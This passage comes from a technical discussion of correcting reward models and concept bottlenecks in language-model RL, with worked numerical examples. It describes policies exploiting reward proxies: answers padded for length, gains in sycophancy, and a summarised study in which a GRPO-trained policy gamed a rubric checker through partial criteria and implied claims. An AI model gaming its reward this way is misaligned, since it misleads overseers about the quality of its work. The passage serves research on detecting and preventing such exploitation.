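A second theorem shows that the developer can identify the cell from measurements of the optimised policies alone. The developer trains one policy on the original reward and another on the corrected reward, then compares the two policies on the true reward and on the average value of each listed spurious feature. Each cell has a different pattern of changes. In practice the changes are never exactly zero, so the developer has to set a margin of error.

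Lamparth and colleagues recommend running best-of-n or brief reinforcement learning from at least two different starting models, and reporting length, confidence and sycophancy along with quality. They also recommend reporting the standard deviation of the scores before and after correction, which would reveal a change of scale.

If the true reward falls, the developer can repeat the test with weaker corrections. If removing half the length weight gives a higher true reward than removing none, the full correction was too strong. If every partial correction does worse than no correction, the correction has probably removed something useful.

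This procedure checks only the features on the list. A policy could keep its length, confidence and sycophancy steady and still become more evasive. Averages can also hide changes, such as when a policy pads half its answers and truncates the rest. Most importantly, the comparison needs a trustworthy measure of true reward, and for open-ended writing the usual substitutes for that measure may share the proxy's errors.

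### What this means for auxiliary heads and adversarial removal

Neither the GRPO experiment, which used a plain length penalty, nor the best-of-n re-test involved a model trained with concept labels. The argument still applies to such models because it concerns the final reward, regardless of how a developer produced it.

In the 80:20 example, training an auxiliary head on correctness labels raised the reward model's weight on the correctness cue from 1.10 to 2.20 but left its weight on length at 1.39. The Gaussian formula with $\beta=1$ and unit variances gives a rough illustration of how this affects the policy. If the cue and length are uncorrelated in the starting model's answers, the labels double the policy's gain in correctness, but mean length rises by 1.39 with or without them. If their covariance is 0.3, the labels increase the rise in length from 1.72 to 2.05, because a stronger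 reward for correctness also favours features correlated with it, including length.

Gold reward kept rising when policies trained on SMORM's score, which is consistent both with this explanation and with the score actually relying less on length.

Removing a reward's correlation with a feature affects the policy differently from removing its weight on that feature. ODIN's target and exact linear erasure both lead to the score $t-0.6s$ in the 80:20 data, where $t$ is correctness and $s$ is length. Suppose that both features have unit variance and that the starting model's answers have the same correlation of 0.6 as the training data. Mean length then changes by $0.6-0.6=0$, so a score that penalises length can produce policies whose answers stay the same length on average. Correctness rises by 0.64, compared with 1.00 under a reward for correctness alone.

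If the correlation in the starting model's answers is only 0.2, mean length falls by 0.4 as the policy starts to cut its answers short. The negative weight on length also raises confidence by 0.3 if length and confidence have a covariance of −0.5. A decorrelated reward therefore avoids shifting length only if the policy's answers resemble the data used to decorrelate it.

Perfect adversarial removal would set the length weight to zero, the case worked through above, with its side effect on confidence. In practice, the guarantee covers at most the training responses. An optimised policy writes responses that neither the encoder nor the adversary was trained on, and their length may affect the representation in ways the adversary never penalised. Removal can also discard information the policy needs, which may be why InfoRM's policy stopped giving final answers.

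### When a policy exploits the concept predictors

How a policy changes during training depends on both the concept bottleneck's readable weights and how features covary across the starting model's answers, so the weights alone are not enough to predict the change.

The bottleneck also gives the policy new errors to exploit, because the reward depends on predicted concepts. Each prediction is the true concept plus an error, $\hat c=c+e$. Suppose true correctness has variance 1, the error has variance 0.25 and the two are independent. Training on $\hat c$ with $\beta=1$ then raises predicted correctness by 1.25 and true correctness by 1.00, so a fifth of the predicted gain is error.

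Independent errors of this kind only waste effort. Errors in real predictors can do more harm, because a policy can find responses where the error is large and the concept's true value is low. The feeding robot did this with a single relevant feature.

The closest evidence from language models comes from rewards based on written criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026), as summarised by Lamparth and colleagues, a weak language model checked each response against a list of criteria, and GRPO trained a policy on the result. The design resembles a bottleneck with an existing language model as the concept predictor. A panel of stronger judges rejected 39% of the policy's newly credited criteria at first and 65% by the end of training.

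The policy had learned to satisfy part of a compound criterion, to imply things that the checker treated as stated, and to mention roughly the right topic. Answers also grew longer, although length was not a criterion. Criteria that required something to be present carried 90.2% of the rubric's weight, and longer answers met more of them. Judges who did not see the rubric rated the trained policy higher than the starting model on completeness, but lower on factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality. The comparison between policies rests on a single training run.

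Named concepts can also conflict. In a 2023 experiment, also described by Lamparth and colleagues, Wu and colleagues used PPO to train a policy on separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. Giving relevance more weight made the answers shorter and lowered the factuality and completeness scores. All three were intended qualities, so the designers could see the trade-off and adjust it, but only after training a policy. This is still an advantage over a single unexplained score.

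By contrast, in the best-of-n test of compositional preference models, the gap between proxy and gold reward grew more slowly than with an ordinary reward model. The two findings are compatible because a bottleneck can slow exploitation when its concept predictor is strong, but fail under longer training when the predictor is weak.

A direct test would train three reward models on the same preferences: an ordinary one, one with auxiliary concept heads and one with a concept bottleneck. It would then optimise the same starting models against each. People would rate the resulting responses on the named concepts and on several features outside the list. If predicted correctness rose while rated correctness did not, the policy would be exploiting the concept predictor. If rated correctness rose along with an unlisted feature such as flattery, the list would be incomplete.

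Developers could use the same ratings to repair the reward model. Tien and colleagues emphasise better data coverage and repeated requests for feedback as ways to separate causes from correlates. Concept labels do not require pairs of answers, so a developer can label the optimised policy's answers, including kinds that never appeared in the original data. The developer can then retrain the concept predictors on these labels and optimise the policy again.
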